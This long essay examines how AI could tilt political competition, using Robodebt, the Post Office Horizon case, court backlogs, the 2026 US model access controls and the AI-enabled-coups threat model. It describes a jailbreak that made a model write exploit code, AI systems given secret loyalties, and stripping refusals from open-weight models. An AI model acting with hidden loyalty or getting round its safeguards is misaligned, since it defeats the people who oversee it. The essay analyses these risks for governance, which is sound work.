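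AI probably matters more for applying a vague standard than for finding one. Deciding whether somebody endangers public safety used to take an official's time, so the state assessed few people. With a model, it can assess everyone whose records or posts it can obtain. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. One law the department relied on sets a very vague standard. It lets the government deport foreigners whose presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences".

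A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government's policy of deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. Testimony at the trial suggested that analysts used an older method, working through about 5,000 names, most from a private website. It is therefore unclear how much the AI contributed.

Screening everyone also shifts an official's discretion from interpreting vague terms to choosing whom to pursue. Suppose a search of tax, building and licensing records finds that six in ten active members of every party have committed a minor breach, and the agency can pursue 500 cases a year. It could choose 500 opposition members, each of whom had broken a rule, without stretching any vague term.

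Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that governments or their police use:

- licence-plate cameras in the United States
- vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, a program to detect welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang
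- Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces

The three researchers followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, using audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative reports. They then looked for features that support any of six authoritarian practices, such as arresting people in advance or maintaining safeguards that exist only for show. They had expected the features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both. The comparison cannot show how common these features are, because they chose systems with enough public documentation in English. They also left features that might prevent abuse for later work.

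Several of their findings concern discretion. Britain has no specific statute on facial recognition, and auditors at the University of Essex noted that the police operating the vans decide for themselves what use is proportionate. In Xinjiang, the grounds for suspicion have included changes in facial expression. The system there collects data with advanced computer vision, but investigators found that simple fixed rules determined whom the police detained. So even a precise rule does not protect people if it is secret and arbitrary.

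AI could also reduce discretion. In "The Death of Rules and Standards" (2017), the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that machines would turn broad standards into "microdirectives". The legislature would set a goal, such as safe driving, and a program would set each driver's speed limit according to the road and weather. People would have the certainty of a rule, but one that fit their circumstances. The organisers of a march could enter the route and expected crowd and receive an answer that bound the police.

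Someone would still have to set the goal and train the program, and that person would have a great deal of discretion. But they would have to use it in advance and for all parties together, whereas a police chief decides knowing who has applied. This safeguard disappears if the government can change the program a month before an election.

A program is also easier to test than a police chief. An auditor can submit the same application twice, change only the party's name, and see whether the answer changes. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck before putting it into general use, and its developers found it wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often. They corrected for this, but a live pilot then showed bias in other directions, and the city abandoned the program. Of the six systems, it was the only one that its operators had formally dismantled.

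### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The best-documented case of automated enforcement by a democratic government is Australia's Robodebt program. The Department of Human Services used it between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. According to the federal judge Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the program took tax office records of a person's employment income, spread the income evenly over two-week periods, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each period. If the average was higher, the person owed a debt unless they explained the difference.

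Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. Many recipients had casual or intermittent work, which put them in a similar position. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar at the Australian National University, warned about the method in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that the department could not possibly have done this.

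The department had compared the two sets of records for years, but it used mismatches only to select about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and an officer checked each one. According to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, officials took people out of this process to raise as many cases in a week as they usually did in a year. The legal magazine LSJ reported that the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016.

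It also left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. The supposed overpayments went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. A person who received a notice in late 2016 might have needed a payslip from a café job six years earlier.

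The government enforced the debts without first proving that people owed them. It deducted money from later benefit payments, kept tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Some paid because they believed the notice, and others had the money taken without their agreement.

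Vague law played little part in this, because the statute was clear enough. It tied benefits to what a person earned in each fortnight, and lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed as before. The department acted as if its program complied with the statute, and recipients had to find out for themselves that it did not.

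Some of them did find out. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* reports that between 2016 and 2022 the lowest tier of the administrative tribunal made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging, about one for every thousand people affected. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so someone who won could do little to help the next person. If the government had appealed, a court would have settled the question for everyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Murphy as writing that much of the distress could have been avoided if the government had either followed the decisions or appealed them. Instead, the government accepted defeat in individual cases and kept the scheme running.

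Several recipients began a class action in November 2019, the same month the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone. In 2021 Murphy declared such debts invalid and approved a settlement of about A$112 million. He saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. A Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Using these, they accused senior officials of misfeasance in public office, which means knowingly or recklessly misusing official power.

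The government settled again, and in June 2026 Beach approved up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). People who had money taken can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, or A$1,000 in some cases where a later recalculation showed they did owe as much as they had paid. People who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the claim harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of these individual payments, thirteen years after the scheme began. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected with the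 debts, which no payment could make up for.

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS News puts the scheme's cost at more than A$2.4 billion. A large bill may deter the next government, but the ministers responsible do not pay it, and by 2026 their party had been out of office for four years.

Robodebt is imperfect evidence about AI and the equal chance. Nobody selected its targets by party, and the coalition that ran it still lost the 2022 election. Its calculations involved little more than division and subtraction. A modern language model could have explained the faulty arithmetic and the legal problem if a minister had asked, but the department's lawyers had already raised the legal problem, and the department went ahead anyway.

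### Records that machines write

Robodebt's formula was simple enough for a critic to explain in a sentence. But if an agency relies on a large neural network, even its own staff may not know why the system picked one person and passed over another. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that opacity can also be deliberate or institutional, and that opaque systems can shield decisions from scrutiny. A citizen who has to rebut the presumption of legality must show what the agency got wrong, which is hard if nobody can say how it reached its decision.

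The British Post Office convictions show how much a presumption in favour of a computer can matter. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, on evidence from a faulty accounting program called Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless the defendant produced evidence to the contrary. Defendants rarely had any, because the Post Office controlled the information about Horizon's errors. Legislation quashed hundreds of these convictions in 2024. Horizon was ordinary software, not advanced AI, and its records were mostly figures.

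AI can also write the explanation. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body-camera footage in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a short sentence and some pictures and asked it to write the official account of an encounter. She thought this might be why such reports did not match the footage, a mismatch she could find only because a camera had been running.

German law requires an authority to give written reasons when it orders immediate enforcement. This restrains the authority partly because good reasons take work to write, and AI weakens the restraint by reducing that work. A model can write five pages for each of a hundred bans, with the right precedents cited. The judge then has a hundred well-argued orders to read, and the stated reasons may have nothing to do with why the official issued the orders.

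Automated decisions can also leave better evidence than human ones. An agency could store every input and the exact version of the program, so that a court could rerun a decision with one fact changed, which it cannot do with a police chief's memory. A California law adopted in 2025 requires police to disclose when AI has drafted a report and to keep the first draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australian agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language and make their algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit such systems.

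Records of this kind help only if they contain information a court can use. Flock Safety, the company behind the American licence-plate cameras, requires police to enter a reason for each search. Sania and colleagues cite investigations which found that officers often typed reasons too vague for anyone to audit the search. A human signature can be just as uninformative. The Israeli army says that analysts verify the targets Lavender proposes, but according to press investigations some spent only 20 seconds on each, checking that the target was male.

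### Orders that need fewer people

Kapp's 1920 putsch failed partly because civil servants would not work for him. Automation removes some of the people who might refuse an order, or carry it out so slowly that a court intervenes first. Its effect is greatest where a right exists mainly as an entry in a database. An agency can stop a benefit, freeze a bank account, cancel a licence or strike a voter off the roll without sending anyone. It still needs police officers to close a printing works, at least until robots can do the job.

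In the spring of 2025, US immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database. A team of 10 to 20 people took a few weeks and got about 6,400 matches. The government then deactivated the records that thousands of students needed to study in the country, in some cases because of traffic offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped. This was simple database matching that an older generation of computers could have done. A capable AI model might have read each file and identified the dropped charges, or it might have found a better-sounding reason to deactivate the record.

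The student records case and Robodebt differed much more in the available remedies than in the technology. Students sued in more than twenty states, judges quickly issued dozens of temporary orders, and the government restored the records before the end of April. Robodebt lasted more than four years. The students could go straight to courts that sit in public and can order interim relief, and many had universities behind them. Benefit recipients had a tribunal that sat in private, and they had no money for lawyers.

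Moscow introduced Sfera as a modern way to pay fares, but it became a tool of enforcement. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and that they arrested past protesters ahead of public holidays, before anyone had demonstrated. Police no longer had to search for the people they wanted to detain, though they still had to make the arrests.

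Shared data can also undo the protection of dividing power between national and local authorities. Flock has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, and businesses and homeowners' associations own some of the data. Informal sharing has let federal agencies obtain data that state laws would have kept from them. The comparison found that such scattered systems can be harder to control than centralised ones, because no one is clearly responsible for them.

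The legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that AI will strengthen states. He argues that autonomous systems have begun to fall outside the distinction between legal and illegal, because a program is not a legal person and does not respond to sanctions. He thinks governments that build such systems into their basic functions lose control of them, and that authoritarian governments are just as vulnerable. If he is right, AI may reduce the advantages an incumbent gets from holding office.

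But an official order still goes out in an agency's name, and a court can annul it without attributing any intention to the program, as Murphy did with Robodebt. Veitch is more convincing about dependence. A ministry that cannot work without a system will find it hard to switch the system off, even when a judge orders it to. This would weaken both the courts and the ministry, but it would not help an opposition party whose members had lost their licences.

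The officials whom automation replaces are also a less reliable safeguard than they may seem. In 1933 most German policemen carried out their orders, and some clerks in any administration delay lawful orders because they dislike the people who would benefit. Software can apply safeguards more consistently. Its designers could make it hold every order against a newspaper until a judge approves it, and no minister could speed it up with a telephone call. The Royal Commission wanted Australia's benefits agency to stop collecting debts while people dispute them, unless a law expressly allows collection, and software could apply that rule to every debtor. The incumbent could have the program rewritten. That would leave a record and require programmers' help, but far fewer people would have to cooperate than in a police force.

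### How many orders the courts can review

Suppose an agency issues 200 orders a week and everyone affected goes to court, but the courts can hear only 50 cases a week. After eight weeks they have reviewed 400 of 1,600 orders, or 25 percent. Now let AI increase the number of orders tenfold while the courts work as before, and then let the courts become ten times faster too. If the courts take the orders in the sequence in which the agency issued them, the position after eight weeks is:

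| Orders issued and reviewed per week | Total issued | Total reviewed | Share reviewed | Still unreviewed | Wait for the newest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 50 | 1,600 | 400 | 25% | 1,200 | 24 weeks |
| 2,000 and 50 | 16,000 | 400 | 2.5% | 15,600 | 312 weeks |
| 2,000 and 500 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 25% | 12,000 | 24 weeks |

The share of orders the courts have dealt with and the wait for a ruling depend only on how fast the agency works relative to the courts. If only the agency speeds up, then by an election at the end of the eighth week the courts will have dealt with the orders from the first day and a half instead of the first two weeks. The person with the newest order will wait six years instead of less than six months. If the courts speed up equally, the share and the wait return to what they were, but ten times as many people live under orders that nobody has checked, because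 the agency issues ten times as many.

This advantage shrinks a good deal if a complaint suspends the order until review. A backlog of unreviewed cases then delays the agency instead of the citizen, which gives the agency a reason to issue fewer and better orders.

Most people do not complain. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that 2,699 people had appealed against benefit debts of all kinds in a year, and that the tribunal had set aside 960 of these debts. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this does not show that a third of all the debts were wrong. The number of appeals was tiny compared with the 20,000 notices the department was sending every week by the end of 2016. AI could tell people in plain language that they have a case and draft the complaint for them. If they all used it, the courts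 would need to speed up even more.

Courts have begun to use AI themselves. The higher regional court in Stuttgart uses a program called OLGA to sort thousands of nearly identical lawsuits over diesel emissions. IBM, which built it, says it cuts the time per case by more than half, which is useful but far short of a tenfold increase in speed. Judges can go much faster if they let a model propose the decision, but if the court and the agency use the same model, the court may repeat the agency's mistakes. Judges who approve a proposal every 20 seconds would also not really be reviewing the orders.

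However, courts do not have to hear every case. An automated scheme applies the same method to everybody, so one ruling on the method can settle hundreds of thousands of claims, as Murphy's declaration did for Robodebt. If 400 officials had each made their own mistakes, the courts would have had to find them one by one. But an agency can defend itself by having the program give a different reason for each order, which would make it harder to show that the cases have anything in common.

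A court could then review a random sample of the orders. With a sample of 400, it could estimate the share of unlawful orders to within about five percentage points. The estimate would be nearly as precise for 16,000 orders as for 1,600, so the agency could not overwhelm this check by issuing orders faster. But if the court found 30 percent of a sample from 16,000 orders unlawful, this would help the other 15,600 people only if the law let the court suspend their orders too.

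## Who would control the AI: incumbents, opposition parties and developers

When the agency in the example above issued ten times as many orders, the wait for a ruling stayed the same if the courts also became ten times faster. Similarly, an opposition party with the same AI as the government may be able to keep up, so AI need not enlarge the political premium.

In the invented newspaper ban, the election is on day 21. If the publisher's lawyers need five days to prepare their complaint and an unusually quick court rules ten days after receiving it, the paper reappears on day 15. If the lawyers use a language model and file on the first evening, it reappears on day 10 and gets five more days of the campaign. The minister has the same model but gains little from it, because a ministry could already draft a single ban easily.

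Even with the same AI tools, the incumbent has powers that the opposition lacks. An opposition party can ask a model which safety rules a pro-government printing company has broken, but it cannot send an inspector there. It has to take its findings to a judge or a newspaper, whereas the incumbent can act by itself.

### How access could become unequal

AI companies have their strongest systems before anyone else can use them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep some systems to themselves, possibly permanently, because an AI that speeds up a company's own research is worth more kept secret than sold. They warn that a few people could gain power this way unnoticed, which could disrupt democratic institutions. They also admit that outsiders know very little about how companies use their own systems.

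A government could get the strongest systems first by running the project itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Supporters of such a race think the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over other states. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same system would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances. Their argument depends on the claim of military advantage, which they take from their opponents and do not defend.

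How much a lead in AI matters depends on the task. A tenant's complaint to a court only has to be good enough, so it makes little difference if the landlord has a slightly better model. But if one side is trying to break into a computer network and the other is trying to secure it, the side with the better model may win every time.

Experts also disagree about whether a lead would last. In Amadori, Behrens and colleagues' *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), one group expects that AI will soon do AI research, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Another expects AI to take over many human tasks without giving anyone overwhelming power. If the second group is right, an incumbent with a lead of a few months has something like a better team of lawyers. If the first is right, the equal chance could depend on who happened to be in office, or in charge of a company,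 at the decisive time. (A third group expects humans to lose control of AI altogether, which would leave incumbents no better off than their rivals.)

### The American controls of 2026

In the United States, the government began to influence who gets the strongest models, and when. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with advanced hacking and cyber defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based partly on classified tests. Officials were to design a framework under which developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

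The order's stated purpose is to protect government computers and critical infrastructure. It lists federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks among those who should get help with access. It does not mention Congress, the courts or political parties.

If a developer released a new top model every three months, a thirty-day head start would put the government ahead of the public for about a third of the year, and an election could fall in one of those periods. The order allows for limits on how officials use a model during the early period. If those limits confine officials to security testing, the head start gives them little political advantage.

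Trump called the framework voluntary and said it should not be read as authorizing a licensing system. Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that he could not lawfully have created a mandatory one without a statute. Ten days after he signed the order, his Commerce Department turned to existing export law.

Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for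 everybody.

The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable find software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a weakness. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

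Anthropic answered that the letter gave no details and that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in the results of these tests, but they make it hard to see why the government restricted only Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people traced the order to Anthropic's sharing a model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and others to an older quarrel with the Pentagon. The government may still have had a good reason to be careful with these models, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts.

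Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on regulations that let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public consultation. Export law had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend it to them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also questions whether the regulations fit this case.

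The episode resembles the newspaper ban. Officials stretched an unclear term, "export". The company obeyed within hours, although it thought the decision was wrong, and customers lost the product while the two sides argued. They settled the dispute by negotiation. On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls, so both models came back on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests, and the company promised the government earlier access to future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

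Two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, to give them time to build a system for testing the security of new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI first gave access to about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but opposed making it the default. The government agreed to a broad release on 8 July.

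Later that month, a CNBC report cited two people who said that the administration now decided which companies got new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reprinted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration gave approvals. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Conner pointed out in October that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

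Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump. His earlier article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describes a hypothetical in which the government secretly treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuses to do the same for the Democrats. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did celebrate the June order in a way that suggests hostility to Anthropic, but hostility to a company does not show that officials were trying to help their party.

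The record shows that an incumbent could decide who gets a model without publishing the criteria. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects to such arrangements because the next administration inherits them, whatever their creators intended. Like the rest of Schmitt's premium on holding power, control over access passes to whoever wins office.

### Coups and lawful rulers

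*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known argument that AI could help a few people take over a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. The paper examines what happens when AI is better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

A report published by the research organisation Forethought describes three dangers. Leaders could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone involved in building an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would remain when a government or army started using it. A few senior people in a company or government could have sole access to the most powerful systems and use them to gain still more power. Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), names heads of AI projects, heads of state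 and military officials as the most likely plotters, and includes established democracies among the places at risk.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes. In the first, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power. He begins with the political premium, and much of what he does may be lawful. In the other two, military officers turn the army's AI against the government, or a private group builds its own robot army. Neither group has a lawful claim to rule. Schmitt's argument adds little about them, because a premium on lawful power does not help someone who breaks the law to get it.

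AI could even make the premium on lawful office less important, because a usurper could get obedience nearly as easily as a minister. If software had run the ministries and made the payments in 1920, Kapp might have needed only the passwords. Designers could prevent this by making such systems obey only the lawful officeholder. But a system that does so regardless of an order's purpose behaves like Wallenstein's officers, and it would have obeyed Göring in February 1933 because he held office lawfully.

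Nobody has yet tried such a coup, so the argument depends on assumptions about what future systems may be able to do and whom they would obey. It is more convincing for office workers than for soldiers and police, whom governments still need in large numbers.

### Cheap models and copies that nobody can recall

But AI is quickly becoming cheaper and more widespread. OpenAI presented Terra, the middle-sized version of GPT-5.6, as competitive with its previous leading model at half the price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds every year. A small party may soon be able to afford an advantage that costs a government a fortune this year.

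Some kinds of help from AI are already very cheap. At OpenAI's launch prices, the largest GPT-5.6 model could read a case file of about 75,000 words and write a complaint of about 7,500 words for about 80 cents, or a little more if it reasoned at length first. In 2025 a Californian tenant, Lynn White, used ChatGPT and another AI tool to overturn her eviction on appeal without a lawyer. Other people have filed complaints that cite cases the AI made up, which can damage a good case, and judges have fined some of them.

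Journalists and legislators can use the same tools. In 2024 the New York Times used AI to transcribe and search hundreds of hours of leaked meeting recordings from an American group preparing to challenge election results. The US House of Representatives announced in 2025 that it would give thousands of its staff an AI assistant. A parliamentary committee that once read a sample of a ministry's contracts could now have a model read all of them.

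Developers of open-weight models spread AI further by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The government could use a letter to make Anthropic switch off Fable because the model ran on servers the company controlled, but it could not recall a model that an opposition party had already downloaded. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the unpublished framework does not ask American companies to submit open-weight models for testing, so officials get no head start on those either.

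The best open models may not be far behind. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of many of its models. On the day Fable returned, Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* (2026) noted that a Chinese model had just matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests.

The spread of published models does most to reduce an incumbent's advantage in tasks where an adequate model is sufficient. It does less in contests, where an older model may lose to a newer one. The government also holds everyone's tax returns and licences, and an opposition party with the same model has no comparable data. Running a model on millions of cases also takes money that a ministry has and a small party lacks.

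### Power without office

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI holds no public office, so it has no political premium in Schmitt's sense. Its chief executive cannot ban a march, and officials can legally ignore his instructions. The developer's power is more like what Hugenberg had as a newspaper owner.

A developer could still damage the equal chance by giving one party a better model than its rivals get, or by adjusting a popular chatbot to describe one candidate more warmly. Voters cannot remove its managers, although customers can go elsewhere and parliament can regulate the company. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who got their strongest models early. If the government makes that choice instead, voters can at least punish it for choosing badly, but unlike a developer, it is also competing in the election.

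A developer can also restrain an incumbent. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began when the company insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government then tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. A developer's refusal protects people only if the government cannot easily buy the same service elsewhere, so the competition that keeps AI cheap for an opposition party also makes such a refusal less effective.

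### Obedience without a chance of winning

With cheap models, the opposition might be able to campaign and sue but still be unable to resist a government that ignored the result. On the earlier calculation's numbers, the losers of an election obey if 4*p* is at least 5*q* − 0.5, where *p* is their chance of winning each later election and *q* their chance of succeeding by force. Suppose AI helps the government to find the organisers of a revolt, and *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Fighting is then worth nothing, so the losers obey even if they have no chance of winning a later election.

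A lower *q* also changes the incumbent's choice. Cancelling elections is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 1 to it, and holding them is worth 1 + 4*p*, where *p* is now its own chance of winning. The results are:

| Chance that force succeeds (*q*) | Losers obey if their chance of winning is at least | Incumbent holds elections if its chance of winning is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 50% |
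| 0.1 | 0% | 62.5% |

When *q* was 0.3, the opposition's staying peaceful was some evidence that it thought it could win at least one election in four. At 0.1, it might stay peaceful whatever its chance of winning, even if it had none. To know whether the chance is open, an observer has to look at how the state treats the parties, for example whose meetings the police allow and who gets on the ballot.

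Two parties cannot both have the 62.5 percent chance of winning shown in the last column, so at least one of them would cancel elections once in office if nothing but fear of revolt stopped it. The bargain just holds at *q* = 0.2 if the two parties are exactly equal, and it fails at any lower value. Elections would then depend on something outside the calculation, such as judges whom officials obey or politicians who would rather lose than cheat.

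Nobody has measured *q*, and AI might also raise it. Cheap drones could help rebels, and a state that depends on a few data centres may be easy to sabotage. But the general strike against Kapp worked because the country could not run without the strikers. If AI and robots did most of their work, a strike would put much less pressure on the government.

### Access for parliaments, courts and the opposition

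Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several groups so that no single group has sole access, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also want access to stay open to many groups. This could become a fairly simple rule for incumbents. Officials may test a new model for security, but they may not use it for anything else until the courts and the legislature's staff, including the opposition's, can use it too.

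The main objection to giving members of parliament access to a dangerous model is security, because each additional user might misuse it or be careless with a password. This risk is a reason to keep the weights on a guarded server, where members can use the model but not copy it. It is a weaker reason to exclude them, since the government already proposes to give selected companies early access.

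An opposition party's access also has to be private. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. If an opposition party used the model to plan a lawsuit against a minister, the company would hold a record of those plans for a month. An incumbent that could demand those records would learn what the opposition was planning.

Governments' own use of AI, by contrast, should be logged. A record of who gave an official system which instructions could show that a minister had asked for a list of opposition donors with unpaid taxes. It will deter him only if someone he does not control can read it, such as a committee with opposition members. For the companies, Stix and colleagues propose written rules on who may use the strongest internal systems, and two internal oversight bodies. Staff who answer to the chief executive may find it hard to stop him, so outside auditors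 would have to see the same records.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. One disloyal or corrupted system then could not control everything. The division of the German police between Berlin and Prussia in early 1932 worked in a somewhat similar way. Having several suppliers would help less if the government could shut down any supplier that displeased it.

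That power could have limits. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair procedure. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write proper standards, and Conner wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override a restriction. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should carry the protections of free speech law, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set such protections for films in 1965, requiring a censor who wants to stop a film to go to court promptly and prove his case. For a model that could really help attackers shut down a power grid, a court might allow the restriction first and hold the hearing within days.

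### What a model should refuse to do

Developers can also train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. The January 2026 version says that people who seize power this way have historically needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to see itself as one of those many hands. It says Claude should refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

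Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately by considering the process (winning an election, for example, as opposed to fraud or coercion), whether the power remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the person acts openly. Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on a law that requires them, because laws could fail to prevent a harmful concentration of power or change to permit one.

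This is the opposite of the official obedience that Schmitt described. An AI that checked only for legality would have helped to enforce the law of 14 July 1933 against other parties, whereas one that followed Anthropic's standard should have refused, because the law removed every means of holding the government to account.

But most steps towards denying opponents an equal chance to win power are less obvious than that law. Like the court that examined the police chief's bans one at a time, a model asked to draft a ban on a single march cannot easily tell whether the ban is such a step. If it refuses too readily, it may obstruct a government that is lawfully dealing with a violent group.

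Schmitt would also have asked who decides what is legitimate. Anthropic, a private company, sets that standard in its constitution, and very many copies of its model apply it. The company can rewrite the constitution, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic also says that the constitution covers its general models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An incumbent that wants a more obedient system could ask for a specialised model, or download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse.
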